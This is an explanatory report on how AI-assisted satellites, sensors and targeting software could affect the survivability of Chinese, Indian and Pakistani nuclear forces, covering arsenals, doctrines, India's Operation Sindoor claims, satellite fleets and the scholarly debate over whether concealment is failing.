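# AI-enabled surveillance and targeting in the nuclear rivalry of China, India and Pakistan

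## Three nuclear arsenals and the idea of a secure second strike

China, India and Pakistan are nuclear-armed neighbours with unsettled borders, and India has fought wars with both of the others. In January 2026 the three had about 980 warheads between them, a tenth of the world's usable stock, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Each government says its weapons deter attack by threatening retaliation. That threat depends on the weapons surviving an enemy's attempt to destroy them, so all three states have made theirs hard to find by keeping them on trucks, in tunnels and, more recently, in submarines. Artificial intelligence (AI) software can now search satellite pictures, drone video and other sensor data far faster than human analysts can. Strategists disagree about whether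 this will expose the hidden weapons, and about what a frightened government would do if it did.

Suppose that in a future crisis Pakistan's army has sent its missile trucks out of their garrisons, and Indian aircraft bomb a shed that one of the trucks entered an hour earlier. Pakistan's commanders would have to judge whether India had been lucky, had an informer, or could follow every truck. If India could follow every truck, Pakistan might have only hours left to use its weapons. A government that believed this would have a reason to fire even if it had never wanted a nuclear war.

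### Why vulnerable forces are dangerous

A second strike is nuclear retaliation by the forces that survive an enemy's attack. It is secure if no attack that a state's enemies could plausibly mount would prevent it. A disarming strike, whether nuclear or conventional (using ordinary explosives), is meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. It is the most ambitious form of counterforce, the targeting of an enemy's weapons and command posts rather than its cities. Counterforce can also have smaller aims, such as reducing the number of warheads that eventually hit the attacker's own territory.

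Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by using nuclear weapons first. It depends on each side being able to hide its weapons, as the table below illustrates. Countries A and B can each find the other's weapons, and each chooses whether to strike first or wait. The figures are A's losses on an invented scale from 0 (peace) to 100 (a full nuclear attack on A).

| | B waits | B strikes |
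|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0 (no nuclear war) | 100 (A loses its weapons and cannot answer) |
| **A strikes** | 20 (B answers with the few weapons it has left) | 60 (the attacks cross and each blunts the other) |

A prefers peace but does not know what B will do. If A thinks B will strike with probability p, A's expected loss is 100p from waiting and 20(1 − p) + 60p, or 20 + 40p, from striking. Striking therefore has the smaller expected loss once p exceeds one third. Better targeting lowers that threshold. If it reduced A's loss from B's retaliation from 20 to 5, A would do better to strike once p exceeded one ninth. B is making the same calculation about A and knows that A is making it, so each side's fear of attack gives the other more reason to fear one.

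If both countries hide their weapons well, B still retaliates in full after a strike by A, so both figures in the bottom row become 100. A's expected loss from waiting is still 100p, which is less than 100 unless A is certain that an attack is coming, so suspicion alone no longer gives A a reason to fire.

The table fits two evenly matched rivals better than it fits South Asia. Pakistan has little prospect of disarming India, so it would not strike first in the hope of escaping retaliation. It would worry about losing its weapons before gaining anything from them, which could lead it to take dangerous steps short of an all-out attack, such as firing one or two weapons to frighten India into stopping, giving field commanders authority to launch, or fitting warheads to missiles early. Vulnerability on one side makes a crisis more dangerous even if the other side's forces are safe.

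### What each state has

None of the three governments publishes its warhead numbers. Most public discussion relies on two series of estimates, the SIPRI yearbook and the Nuclear Notebook column in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, are lead authors of both, so agreement between the two series does not independently confirm the estimates.

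The table below shows the number of warheads by delivery system in 2026. The figures for China come from a Notebook table, *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), by Kristensen and colleagues, and the rest come from Kristensen and Korda.

| | China | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 509 | 104 | 126 |
| Aircraft | 20 | 48 | 36 |
| Submarines | 72 | 12 | 0 |
| Made for missiles not yet in service | 19 | 26 | 8 |
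| **Total** | **620** | **190** | **170** |
| Of these, on missiles or at operational bases | up to 34 | about 12 | 0 |

China has about 475 land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles able to reach the mainland United States, and another 300 for the DF-26, a truck-borne missile whose range of about 4,000 kilometres covers all of India. The DF-26 is dual-capable, meaning that it can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and the Notebook team assumes that roughly a third of its launchers have a nuclear role. India's missiles run from the Prithvi-II, with a range of 250 to 350 kilometres, to the Agni-V, with more than 5,000. Pakistan's run from the Nasr, with a range of 70 kilometres, to the Shaheen-II, its longest-range missile in service, with 2,000.

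These numbers are less certain than they look in a table. For the Indian total, according to The Week's *How big is India's nuclear arsenal* (2026), the Federation's researchers started with an outside estimate that India had made about 730 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium, give or take 170. At four kilograms per warhead, that is enough for 140 to 225 warheads. They settled on 190 by considering how many launchers India has to arm and assuming that it keeps some plutonium in reserve.

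China's arsenal is hard to estimate because of its new missile silos, the underground launch tubes it has been building in its northern deserts. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) can match the Pentagon's figure of more than 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 of them to these silos, so about a quarter of the total rests on a guess about how many warheads China has made for them. They are still more confident about China than about India or Pakistan, where information is scarcer. The Pentagon expects China to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030.

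Forecasts are even less reliable. In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought that Pakistan might have 60 to 80 warheads by 2020. In *New Nuclear Notebook* (2018), the Federation of American Scientists thought that the stockpile could reach 220 to 250 by 2025. In *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) put it at about 170 and found no growth since their previous estimate.

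### Three doctrines

A nuclear doctrine is a government's account of when and how it would use its nuclear weapons. China's stated doctrine is the simplest of the three. China pledges no first use, meaning that it would use nuclear weapons only after a nuclear attack, and says this pledge holds "at any time and under any circumstances". It repeated the policy in a November 2025 white paper on arms control.

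Doubts about China's no-first-use pledge centre on how it would respond to a conventional attack on its nuclear forces. Kristensen and colleagues report that Chinese officials have privately said in the past that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons in that case. The Pentagon also thinks Beijing might consider a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack that threatened the viability of its nuclear forces or their command. But Kristensen and colleagues see little evidence that the government has departed from its stated policy, and they think its threshold for nuclear use is probably high. The ambiguity still matters because better sensors and accurate conventional missiles make such an attack more plausible.

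India has pledged no first use of nuclear weapons since 1999. NE Herald's *Big nuclear shift* gives the official trigger for retaliation as a nuclear attack on Indian territory or on Indian forces anywhere, which would include troops who had crossed into Pakistan. In 2003 India added that it might also answer a major chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. SIPRI notes that India reaffirmed this exception in 2018, amid growing debate about its commitment to the pledge as a whole. The 2003 statement also threatens "massive" retaliation for a nuclear first strike of any size, a threat central to much of the rivalry with Pakistan.

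Pakistan refuses to make such a pledge towards India. NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative in Washington, lists it as having no declared no-first-use policy, though the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, another Washington group, says it has promised not to use nuclear weapons first against states without them. India's conventional forces are superior, and Pakistan wants India to expect nuclear use if they advance too far. Pakistani officials at first spoke of a "credible minimum deterrent". After Pakistan developed tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield, they began to speak of "full spectrum" deterrence, a nuclear answer for every level of attack. The clearest example is the Nasr missile, which has a range of 70 kilometres and can do little except hit an invading army. Pakistan has 24 launchers for it.

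The Indian and Pakistani doctrines fit together badly. India has promised massive retaliation even if Pakistan fires a single Nasr at an Indian tank column. But Pakistan would still have missiles that can reach Delhi and Mumbai, and a Pakistani general might well doubt that India would risk those cities over a tank column. India could make its threat more believable by acquiring the means to destroy Pakistan's longer-range missiles at the start of a war. Pakistan would then have to fear a disarming strike in any serious war, and India's no-first-use pledge would reassure it very little, since the pledge does not cover conventional missiles. The stability–instability paradox is an argument in the other direction, that safety from all-out nuclear war makes smaller wars more likely.

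### How the forces have survived

A mobile launcher is a truck or rail vehicle that carries and fires a missile and can be hidden by moving or sheltering it. China has about 130 road-mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles, in addition to its DF-26s, and Pakistan relies on truck-mounted launchers for its land-based missiles. These vehicles are fairly easy to locate in peacetime. Kristensen and colleagues print map coordinates for China's missile brigades, and their work on Pakistan draws on commercial satellite pictures of army garrisons that appear to contain newer launchers. The trucks become hard to find once they have left their garrisons and dispersed, so their survival depends largely on whether a government sends them out in time and whether anybody can track them afterwards.

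China also hides launchers in tunnels across vast mountainous areas, and Kristensen and colleagues argue that even a large nuclear power could therefore not stop it from retaliating with at least some of its missiles. They offer no calculation, but the arithmetic of disarming strikes supports their argument. Pakistan's land force is much smaller, with 126 launchers by SIPRI's count, and has far less territory to hide in. An attacker who destroyed 95 per cent of the launchers would leave about six. Six warheads on Indian cities would be a catastrophe that no sane Indian government would risk lightly. But Pakistan would have lost 120 launchers in a day, and its government may not be willing to wait for such a strike just because six would survive.

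Warhead storage matters as well as launchers, because all three states have traditionally stored their warheads apart from their missiles. China keeps most of its warheads in a hardened central store in the Qinling mountains and in regional stores. In a crisis, the Central Military Commission, through which the Communist Party commands the armed forces, would release them to missile brigades by road or rail. Analysts describe six stages of alert between day-to-day readiness and the order to fire. Pakistan also stores its warheads separately, according to Kristensen and Korda, and India long did so for its whole force.

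Storing warheads apart from their missiles guards against theft, accident and a rogue officer, and it reassures neighbours that no surprise attack is coming. It becomes riskier as surveillance improves, because an enemy may not need to find 126 trucks if it can find the much smaller number of places where the warheads are kept, or watch the roads that lead out of them. The obvious remedy is to mate the warheads early, which means fitting them to their missiles in advance so that they can be launched quickly. India has been moving this way by sealing missiles into canisters, and SIPRI's 2026 estimate is the first to list any Indian warheads, about 12, as deployed. Early mating makes a disarming strike harder, but it also makes an unauthorised or mistaken launch easier.

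A force that cannot be sure of hiding can also try to fire before it is hit. In November 2021 a Chinese launch battalion on exercise learned that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. The standard drill was to evacuate, but the commander ordered the troops to launch on the spot, and they did. Kristensen and colleagues, who recount the episode, add that it is not publicly known whether the unit's role was nuclear or conventional. The same idea on a national scale is launch on warning, in which a country fires after sensors report incoming missiles but before they land. The Pentagon believes that China is building the satellites and radars for this. Launch on warning is compatible with a no-first-use policy as long as the warning is correct.

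Submarines are, in principle, the best place to hide nuclear missiles, because they can stay under water for months. China has six missile submarines, with 72 missiles in total, and the Pentagon says they conduct near-continuous patrols. India has three, the latest of which, *Aridhaman*, joined the fleet in April 2026. The Arms Control Association's *India Commissions Third Ballistic Missile Submarine* (2026) calls three a crucial threshold for round-the-clock operations, since one boat can patrol while another trains and a third is in dock. Pakistan has none, but it is developing a submarine-launched cruise missile, the Babur-3, which Kristensen and Korda expect no earlier than 2027.

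The Chinese and Indian submarine fleets are less secure than that summary suggests. China's boats are noisy by American and Russian standards, and in a war China would probably keep them in defended waters near its own coast. India's only operational submarine missile, the K-15, has a range of 700 kilometres, so a boat carrying it must come close to an enemy's shore to threaten much. A longer-range missile, the K-4, is still in testing. Submarines also make it impractical to store warheads apart from missiles. A boat that had to surface in mid-crisis to assemble its weapons would lose the benefit of being hidden, according to an article in India's World, an Indian magazine. A real second strike from the sea therefore requires submarines to sail with warheads already mated to their missiles, but both governments have historically been reluctant to hand warheads over in peacetime.

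Aircraft are the most vulnerable part of all three forces. They can scatter to other airfields, but those are fixed targets that an enemy would bomb even in a conventional war. This matters little for China, which assigns only about 20 warheads to bombers. India assigns a quarter of its warheads to aircraft and Pakistan a fifth, and these aircraft can also carry conventional weapons. A raid on a Pakistani airbase meant to win control of the air could therefore look to Pakistan like the first stage of a disarming strike.

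### A lopsided triangle

Two-sided models of deterrence suit these three states poorly because each measures itself against a different rival. China measures itself mainly against the United States, which has about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile, six times as many as China. Four fifths of the warheads on China's land-based missiles are on intercontinental missiles, which have far more range than China needs against India. Kristensen and colleagues list Indian improvements as only one of several likely reasons for China's silo programme. Others include American missile defences, Russian modernisation and national prestige.

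The hundred or so warheads that China assigns to the DF-26 alone equal more than half of India's stockpile, and China could also fire some of the missiles intended for America at India. India therefore arms against both neighbours, as the Federation of American Scientists (2024) noted when it described new Indian weapons and moves towards higher readiness. About 40 of India's land-based warheads are on the Prithvi-II and Agni-I, whose ranges suit targets in Pakistan, and about 48 are on the three longest-range Agnis, whose ranges suit targets in China. In recent years most of the new investment has gone into the longer-range missiles.

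Pakistan arms only against India and has nearly as many warheads, 170 to India's 190. It cannot tell which Indian weapons are meant for China. An Agni-V with three warheads could be used against Pakistan, and a satellite that India launches to watch Tibet also passes over Pakistani Punjab. When India adds something to keep up with China, Pakistan has to count all of it as a potential threat. China, which is focused on the United States, may hardly have noticed that it started this process.

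## What China, India and Pakistan have built to watch and target each other

To destroy a missile truck, an army must find, identify and track it, decide to attack, strike, and assess whether the attack worked. Military writers call these six steps the kill chain. China, India and Pakistan are each adding AI to parts of the chain, mainly to fight conventional wars. Outsiders know about this work largely from generals who have reason to boast and from newspapers in rival countries, so the source of each claim matters.

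### From sensor to strike

Finding a target starts with a sensor. Optical satellites take photographs, so they need daylight and a gap in the clouds. Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and build pictures from the echoes. They work at night and through cloud, but their pictures are grainy and people need training to read them. AI software can search both kinds of picture with a neural network, a program trained on thousands of labelled examples to recognise objects such as launchers and aircraft. The software draws a box around each object it detects and adds a label and a confidence score. Its operators choose the minimum score for sending a detection to an analyst. If they set it low, the software misses fewer launchers but mistakes more civilian vehicles, such as milk tankers, for launchers.

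No software can recover detail that the sensor did not record. At a resolution of 50 centimetres, each pixel covers a square of ground 50 centimetres wide, so a launcher truck 15 metres long and 3 metres wide fills about 180 pixels. That is enough to tell a large truck from a small one, though perhaps not a missile launcher from a mobile crane.

Identification therefore usually takes more than one sensor. Every radar and radio set transmits at particular frequencies and in a particular pattern. Receivers in two places can locate a transmitter by comparing the directions from which its signal arrives. Software then matches the signal against a library of known equipment and checks images of the same spot for a suitable object. Combining sources this way, which engineers call fusion, makes camouflage less useful because a net that hides a truck from a camera doesn't hide its radio signal. If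 the crew keeps the radio off, there is no radio signal to detect.

Trucks are harder to track than to find because they move. An hour after the last sighting, a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 5,000 square kilometres. Drones can watch one place for hours but have to survive the enemy's air defences, and a satellite in low orbit passes out of view within minutes. AI can shrink the circle by estimating where a unit will go next, if it has a record of the roads and sites the unit has used before. The estimate is good when units repeat past movements and poor when they do something new, as a unit hiding from a real attack would try to do.

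Military staffs increasingly make targeting decisions with the help of decision-support systems, software that combines data and proposes assessments or targets to a human commander. These systems can rank targets by the threat they pose, how soon they are likely to move and which weapons can reach them. This saves hours when a staff has to match hundreds of targets with aircraft and missiles, but it saves less time when a target is politically dangerous and the commander has to wait for the government.

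Choosing a target quickly does not guarantee a fast or accurate strike. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour needs 20 minutes to cover 300 kilometres. Wind pushes artillery shells off course, and an enemy can jam the satellite navigation signals that guide many weapons. The Secure World Foundation, an American space-policy group, found that countries in active wars now attack space systems only with jamming, false signals and other non-destructive methods (Business Standard, *The next war could begin in orbit*, 2026).

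Damage assessment means comparing images from before and after a strike. Software does this well for craters and collapsed roofs, but it can't determine whether a blocked tunnel held a launcher or whether a burnt truck was a decoy. It also can't assess the damage until another satellite or drone passes over. A general trying to silence a few guns can accept that uncertainty, but a government attempting a disarming strike would need to know that almost none of its rival's nuclear forces had survived.

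The table below uses invented timings to show how much time AI could save in an attack on a truck that a satellite has just photographed.

| Minutes needed to | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Send the picture to the ground | 15 | 15 |
| Search it and identify the truck | 150 | 5 |
| Choose a weapon and approve the attack | 60 | 20 |
| Fly the missile to the target | 20 | 20 |
| **Total** | **245** | **60** |

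Suppose the truck stays two hours at each hiding place. Without AI the missile always arrives too late, but with AI it arrives in time if the satellite took its picture during the first hour of the stop. The chance that a pass falls in that hour is one in 48 if a satellite passes once every two days, and one in two if one passes every two hours. Faster software is therefore much more useful to a country that has many satellites, which is one reason to follow the satellite programmes as closely as the AI.

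Errors also build up along the chain. If each of the six steps succeeds nine times out of ten, the whole chain succeeds only about 53 per cent of the time.

### India's 94 per cent

The fullest public account of AI in fighting between any of these states comes from one Indian officer, Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran the army's information systems during Operation Sindoor, India's name for its strikes on Pakistan in May 2025. He briefed reporters on 6 October that year. ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India’s first AI-enabled operation*, Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025) and The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets* all rely on that briefing, so their agreement is good evidence of what Sahni said but does not confirm that it was true.

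Sahni described about 23 software applications that together gave commanders a single picture of operations, intelligence and supplies, with feeds from drones, radars, satellites and other sensors on one screen. AI tools, including small language models, summarised the previous three hours and drew heat maps, which a joint control centre used to decide where to send resources. The applications also covered assessment after strikes. Another tool, built with the national weather service, forecast wind up to 200 kilometres inside enemy territory so that long-range artillery crews could correct their aim. ThePrint reported that it forecast 48 hours ahead and Rediff reported 72, figures that reporters could not check.

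If Sahni's account is accurate, India used AI at nearly every step of the chain. He also said that humans stayed in the loop throughout. He expected a military language model to be working about six months after the briefing, and said India would deploy the tools on all its borders when needed, including the one with China.

Indian agencies had stored 26 years of data on Pakistani radio and radar emissions, recording the frequency and signature of each piece of equipment, which unit held it and where it had moved. For an electronic intelligence application, the army trained a model on these records and added live feeds. According to The Tribune, Sahni said this gave 94 per cent accuracy, the figure that made headlines, and let the army pinpoint where a gun or missile unit "would be located on the border". Rediff reports that he claimed "over 90 per cent" for tracking enemy sensors and the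 units they belong to.

The figure concerns locating guns and missile units near the border, chiefly through the signals their equipment gives off, but its exact meaning is unclear. It could mean that a unit was at the predicted spot 94 times out of 100, that the software named the equipment correctly 94 times out of 100, or that India found 94 of every 100 units present. Only the last would account for the units India missed, and calculating it would require a complete list of Pakistani positions. Press accounts of the briefing include no sample size, no definition of how close a location had to be to count as correct, and no outside check. A general describing a recent campaign also has an interest in impressing Pakistan and his own public.

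The army's success with guns near the border would be hard to repeat with nuclear launchers. Guns and air-defence units on a tense frontier train in the same districts year after year and often use their radios and radars, so 26 years of records contain thousands of examples. Pakistan's longer-range launchers spend most of their time in garrison. If they dispersed for a war, they could go to sites that don't appear in the records and keep radio silence. The Shaheen-II doesn't need to go near the border. Among Pakistan's nuclear-capable missiles, only the short-range Nasr would have to move close to the front, where Indian sensors are densest, so Sahni's claim comes closest to being true of the Nasr.

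Software with this accuracy could also produce mostly false alarms in a search, because other trucks would far outnumber launchers. If Pakistan had 100 launchers on the road among 100,000 other trucks, and India's software classified each vehicle correctly 94 per cent of the time, the software would flag 94 launchers and 6,000 ordinary trucks. Only about one flagged vehicle in 65 would be a launcher. Other sensors could rule out some of the false alarms, but a 94 per cent success rate on equipment that India already knows about is little guide to how well that would work.

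Other accounts have claimed more than the army did. According to an article in South Asian Voices, an online magazine of the Stimson Center in Washington, AI targeting was used in the May 2025 fighting to strike major cities and military bases directly, whereas Sahni described software that helped people find, rank and hit targets. Official sources contain almost nothing about AI in nuclear forces. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, surveyed government papers, technical journals and press reports for SIPRI and found that Indian officials mostly discuss AI for drones, border security and conventional warfare, and are reluctant to talk about nuclear uses.

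India has had more trouble with its satellites than with its software. It plans to launch 52 surveillance satellites with AI functions over five years, according to South Asian Voices. Its air force also wants high-altitude pseudo-satellites, which are aircraft that stay up for very long periods and could watch one area continuously. They would help most with tracking, which satellites do badly. But India lost two important imaging satellites to rocket failures within eight months. EOS-09, which carried a radar that can see through cloud, failed to reach orbit on 18 May 2025, days after the ceasefire. EOS-N1, built by the defence ministry's research agency, was lost on 12 January 2026. It was a hyperspectral satellite, which measures light in many narrow colour bands and can distinguish painted metal or a camouflage net from real leaves.

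After the second failure, India launched nothing for almost eight months. Lele (2026), in *ISRO’s comeback with the successful launch of EOS-05*, writes that the losses affected India's strategic preparedness and questions how fast the country can replace critical satellites. Lele lists ten satellites in India's EOS series. Four failed on launch, and two of the working ones carry radar.

The satellite that ended the pause, EOS-05, was launched on 4 September 2026. It is heading for a very high orbit, from which it can observe the same region almost continuously, but its sharpest sensor has a resolution of about 42 metres. A single pixel covers nearly 40 times the area of a launcher truck, so the satellite might show smoke, floods or a large new construction site, but not a truck. Private firms are another source of images. GalaxEye, a start-up in Bengaluru, launched a satellite combining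 optical and radar sensors in May 2026. IANS's *GalaxEye plans two new OptoSAR satellites after Mission Drishti* (2026) reports that the satellite ran into trouble after a solar storm. The company plans to launch two more within 24 months.

### China's satellites and the company that labels pictures

China has far more satellites than either neighbour. In December 2025 the Pentagon counted more than 510 Chinese satellites for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), the collection and reading of information about an enemy's forces, according to SatNews' *DoD Report* (2025). The Pentagon's previous report gave a figure of more than 360, according to SpaceNews. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the number tripled between 2018 and January 2024. These totals are probably about right, even though the Pentagon has its own reasons to stress Chinese strength, because satellites are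 hard to hide and both governments and amateurs track them. It is harder to say how many of the 510 the army controls, or how many could pick out a truck.

On 10 September 2026 a single Long March rocket launched six more of China's Yaogan satellites, according to The News International's *China launches 6 new remote sensing satellites in one shot* (2026). *Yaogan* means "remote sensing", and foreign analysts regard the series as military. A 2025 study by an Indian defence institute, the Manohar Parrikar Institute, described ocean surveillance as one of the series' main purposes and judged its images good enough to detect, and probably classify, large ships. Missile trucks are harder to find, because they can hide under bridges, while a warship is more than 100 metres long and sits on a plain background.

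Nobody outside China knows how much of this fleet's time goes to India. A former official of India's space agency told the news site ThePrint that "each inch of our territory is under surveillance". Chinese satellites probably do photograph all of India now and then, but that does not mean they watch any particular Indian launcher for long enough for China to attack it. As with its missiles, China designed much of this system with the United States in mind. SpaceNews links the system to a Chinese concept called multi-domain precision warfare, which combines AI, large data sets and space systems to direct attacks on an opponent's weak points.

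The evidence that China uses AI to analyse surveillance images is indirect. Saalman found that CASIC, a state missile-maker, began work by 2015 on recognising targets with neural networks and on combining data from several radars. China's ground force has given contracts to 4Paradigm, a company that sells software for modelling and decision-making, though a contract is weak evidence that a system works. Saalman also lists the commercial Jilin-1 satellites and the five satellites of the Taijing-4 03 group among Chinese systems that use AI. For the DF-26 missile, Saalman says only that AI pattern recognition would help it hit moving ships. Saalman cautions that open sources often do not reveal what the AI does.

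The evidence is much better for MizarVision, a private firm in Hangzhou, because it posts its results online. Its software labels military objects in satellite images. In February 2026, as the United States prepared to attack Iran, the company published sharp, annotated images of American aircraft at bases in the Middle East. FlightGlobal reported that the company also tracked two aircraft carriers on their way to the region. Many commentators took this as a display of Chinese satellite power.

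The company owns no satellites. Hu Bo, who directs a maritime research centre at Peking University, told Pekingnology (2026), a newsletter on Chinese affairs, that he was "100% sure" Chinese satellites had not taken the pictures, and that they came from American and European ones. He compared the time and viewing angle of each picture with the published orbits of satellites, and checked whether the level of detail matched what Chinese satellites record.

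A hostile American committee, the House Select Committee on China, then reached a similar conclusion in *Airbus Space Likely Provided Satellite Imagery of U.S. Military Assets to China* (2026). It followed four Airbus satellites over 48 hours and found moments when one was in the right position, could point its camera at the base and had enough daylight. The committee concluded that Airbus was the most plausible source of the pictures. Its evidence shows that Airbus satellites could have taken them, but not that they did.

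Part of the case against a Chinese origin looks weak, however. The committee wrote in its letter that Chinese satellites cannot yet record detail finer than a metre. But the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri, 2026) describes a Chinese civil satellite, the TEE-01B, with a resolution of about 50 centimetres, which Iran's Revolutionary Guards reportedly acquired once it was in orbit. China denied a similar report published in the Financial Times. The argument from orbits and timing does not depend on resolution. If that argument is right, China contributed the labelling to the February pictures, which anybody with money and similar software could have done.

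Ifri thinks that MizarVision's pictures, alongside the satellite, may have contributed to Iranian targeting in spring 2026. The committee pointed out that an Iranian strike later destroyed aircraft of the types that the company had identified at one base. Iran had known for decades where the air bases were, but the labelled pictures would have shown which aircraft were parked there that week. The US State Department sanctioned MizarVision and Chang Guang, the company behind Jilin-1, VOA reported. According to Liu's *Chinese company that tracked US bombers over Iran wears sanctions with pride*, MizarVision now boasts of the sanctions in its job advertisements.

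IANS's *Chinese AI firm exposes Pakistani defence installations and assets* (2026), which relays an article from India's Sunday Guardian, describes pictures of a Pakistani air base and warships that MizarVision released in June 2026. Pictures taken on 15 April showed Pakistan building a concrete hangar 50 to 70 metres long at Nur Khan air base near Islamabad, next to a spot that an Indian cruise missile had hit. Others, dated 5 June, showed a Pakistani naval group in a Sri Lankan port. MizarVision's software had outlined and tagged the ships, including an Agosta-90B attack submarine.

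The Sunday Guardian read this as a message from Beijing to Pakistan that it had no secrets. Pekingnology had warned against that sort of inference when it wrote about the earlier pictures, saying that sometimes a company just wants publicity. The military content was also modest. The hangar was a large, fixed building, and IANS relayed the pictures about two months after the satellite photographed the base. Software can outline a hangar, but the claim that this one would shelter two to four fighters of particular types is a guess based on its size. The submarine was tied up on the surface, where someone on the quay could have photographed it with a phone.

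Even so, these labelled pictures matter to Pakistan, because an air force that repairs a base after an attack has to assume that India, China and anyone online can watch the work. India faces the same problem because the same cameras can see its bases.

### Pakistan's AI centre and its six satellites

Pakistan has published much less than India about its military AI. Its best-known institution is the air force's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Computing (CENTAIC), set up in 2020. South Asian Voices describes its work as automatic threat recognition, data fusion and cognitive electronic warfare, in which jamming equipment adjusts itself to enemy signals. All of this work either supports the early steps of the chain or disrupts the enemy's chain. CENTAIC has no public figure comparable to India's 94 per cent, and its reputation is based on descriptions of its aims.

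Indian politicians have suspected that Chinese systems enter Pakistan's air force through the centre. Rahul Gandhi, a leader of the Indian opposition, raised the centre's links with China in parliament after the May 2025 fighting. The South Asian Voices article found mostly local development and training, with some research exchanges, and no sign of shared operational systems or live data links through the centre. This is one analyst's reading of open sources, which would not reveal a secret data link.

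Pakistan put six Earth-observation satellites into orbit between January 2025 and April 2026, as the table shows. Its space agency had managed only nine launches in the previous six decades. ThePrint's *Pakistan’s spy satellite network watching India has grown faster than ever* (2026) investigated the increase.

| Satellite | Launch | Rocket | Reported purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAUSAT-1 | 14 January 2025 | American (Falcon 9) | Small Earth-observation satellite |
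| PRSC-EO1 | 17 January 2025 | Chinese | Earth observation |
| PRSS-2 | 31 July 2025 | Chinese | High-resolution pictures |
| HS-1 | 19 October 2025 | Chinese | Hyperspectral pictures |
| PRSC-EO2 | February 2026 | Chinese | High-resolution pictures, AI-assisted processing |
| PRSC-EO3 | April 2026 | Chinese | High-resolution pictures, AI-assisted processing |

Pakistan says the satellites serve civilian purposes such as agriculture and disaster management, according to The Week's *Built to watch India?* (2026). ThePrint calls them spy satellites. Both descriptions can be accurate, since the same camera can photograph a wheat crop and an airfield on one pass. Ashwin Prasad Rao, an Indian space analyst, told ThePrint that virtually every civilian Earth-observation satellite can also serve a military, and that the Sun-synchronous orbit used by most of the six is an ordinary choice. A satellite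 in that orbit passes over each place at about the same local time, so shadows fall in much the same way in every picture and software can more easily spot what has changed.

PRSC-EO3 is the exception, as anyone can check from orbital data. COMSPOC, an American company that tracks objects in space, pointed out that the satellite's orbit is tilted at 38 degrees to the equator, so it never goes further north or south than 38 degrees. A satellite in such an orbit spends much of its time near those limits. By simple geometry, PRSC-EO3 spends about 20 per cent of each orbit between 30 and 38 degrees north, a band that includes Kashmir, Lahore, Islamabad and much of northern India, compared with about 4.5 per cent for a satellite in a Sun-synchronous orbit. But it lacks worldwide coverage and steady lighting, and some of its passes come at night, when an optical camera is of little use. A designer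 interested mainly in northern India and Pakistan would choose an orbit like this, but the orbit alone doesn't show whether the aim is to watch Indian tank columns or Pakistani floods.

The six satellites cannot track military movements in real time, although ThePrint writes that they can. ThePrint itself estimates that together they map Indian territory at least once every two days. They pass over some places more often, and PRSC-EO3 may pass over Kashmir several times a day, but a few passes a day give only a series of snapshots. In the worked example above, a truck that moved every two hours would usually escape. A fleet of this size is much better at detecting that an armoured division has left its barracks or that an airfield has filled up. This is useful to Pakistan in a crisis, and may even calm one if the images show that the barracks are still full.

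Pakistan can also buy satellite pictures, but the Iran war showed that the supply can stop. In April 2026 Planet Labs, an American satellite company, withheld pictures of Iran and the surrounding war zone after a request from the US government. Pakistan would have to expect the same in a war with India. Its own satellites reduce that risk, though all but the smallest of the six were launched on Chinese rockets. In 2018 China also gave Pakistan access to the military-grade signal of BeiDou, its satellite navigation system, and Indian officials say that Pakistan has since stopped relying on the American GPS. If they are right, China now helps Pakistan both find targets and guide missiles to them.

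## Will AI expose hidden nuclear forces? The two main views

The satellites, drones and software that China, India and Pakistan are acquiring for conventional war could also help them look for nuclear weapons. Scholars have argued for about a decade over how well such a search could work. Some think that concealment is failing and that the smaller nuclear powers will suffer most. Others expect hidden forces to survive, because hiding costs little and a disarming strike has to be almost perfect. Most of these scholars were writing about the United States and its rivals, and their arguments apply somewhat differently in South Asia.

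### The case that concealment is failing

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American political scientists, gave the first view its best-known form in a 2017 article, which they summarised in International Security's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. They write that governments have protected nuclear weapons by hardening them (putting them in reinforced silos and bunkers), by hiding them, and by having enough weapons of different kinds that some would survive any attack. They argue that accurate warheads now undermine hardening, better sensors undermine hiding, and large cuts in arsenals since the Cold War have weakened the protection that comes from numbers.

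Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead fired from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and would have about a 90 per cent chance today. If an attacker aimed two such warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead hit or missed independently, about 166 silos would have survived in 1985 and about two would survive now. Accurate warheads can also be smaller. In some cases, they say, a low-yield nuclear weapon or even a conventional one would now be enough to destroy the target, with far fewer deaths nearby. In this region, these gains in accuracy matter mostly for China and its new silos, because India and Pakistan keep most of their missiles on vehicles.

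Mobile missile launchers rely on being hard to find. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's. Since then the United States has acquired better radar satellites, drones and unattended ground sensors. It collects more kinds of signals for longer periods and gets the results to commanders sooner. Lieber and Press list AI among several technologies that add to these improvements. They still call finding mobile forces "a major challenge", but they expect the trend to widen the gap between strong and weak nuclear powers. In their view, the strongest should be able to keep their own weapons safe while threatening those of other countries, and countries with small arsenals will struggle. A reviewer of their article in South Asian Voices put Pakistan on the weak side of that gap, but doubted that even very accurate weapons could destroy an arsenal completely.

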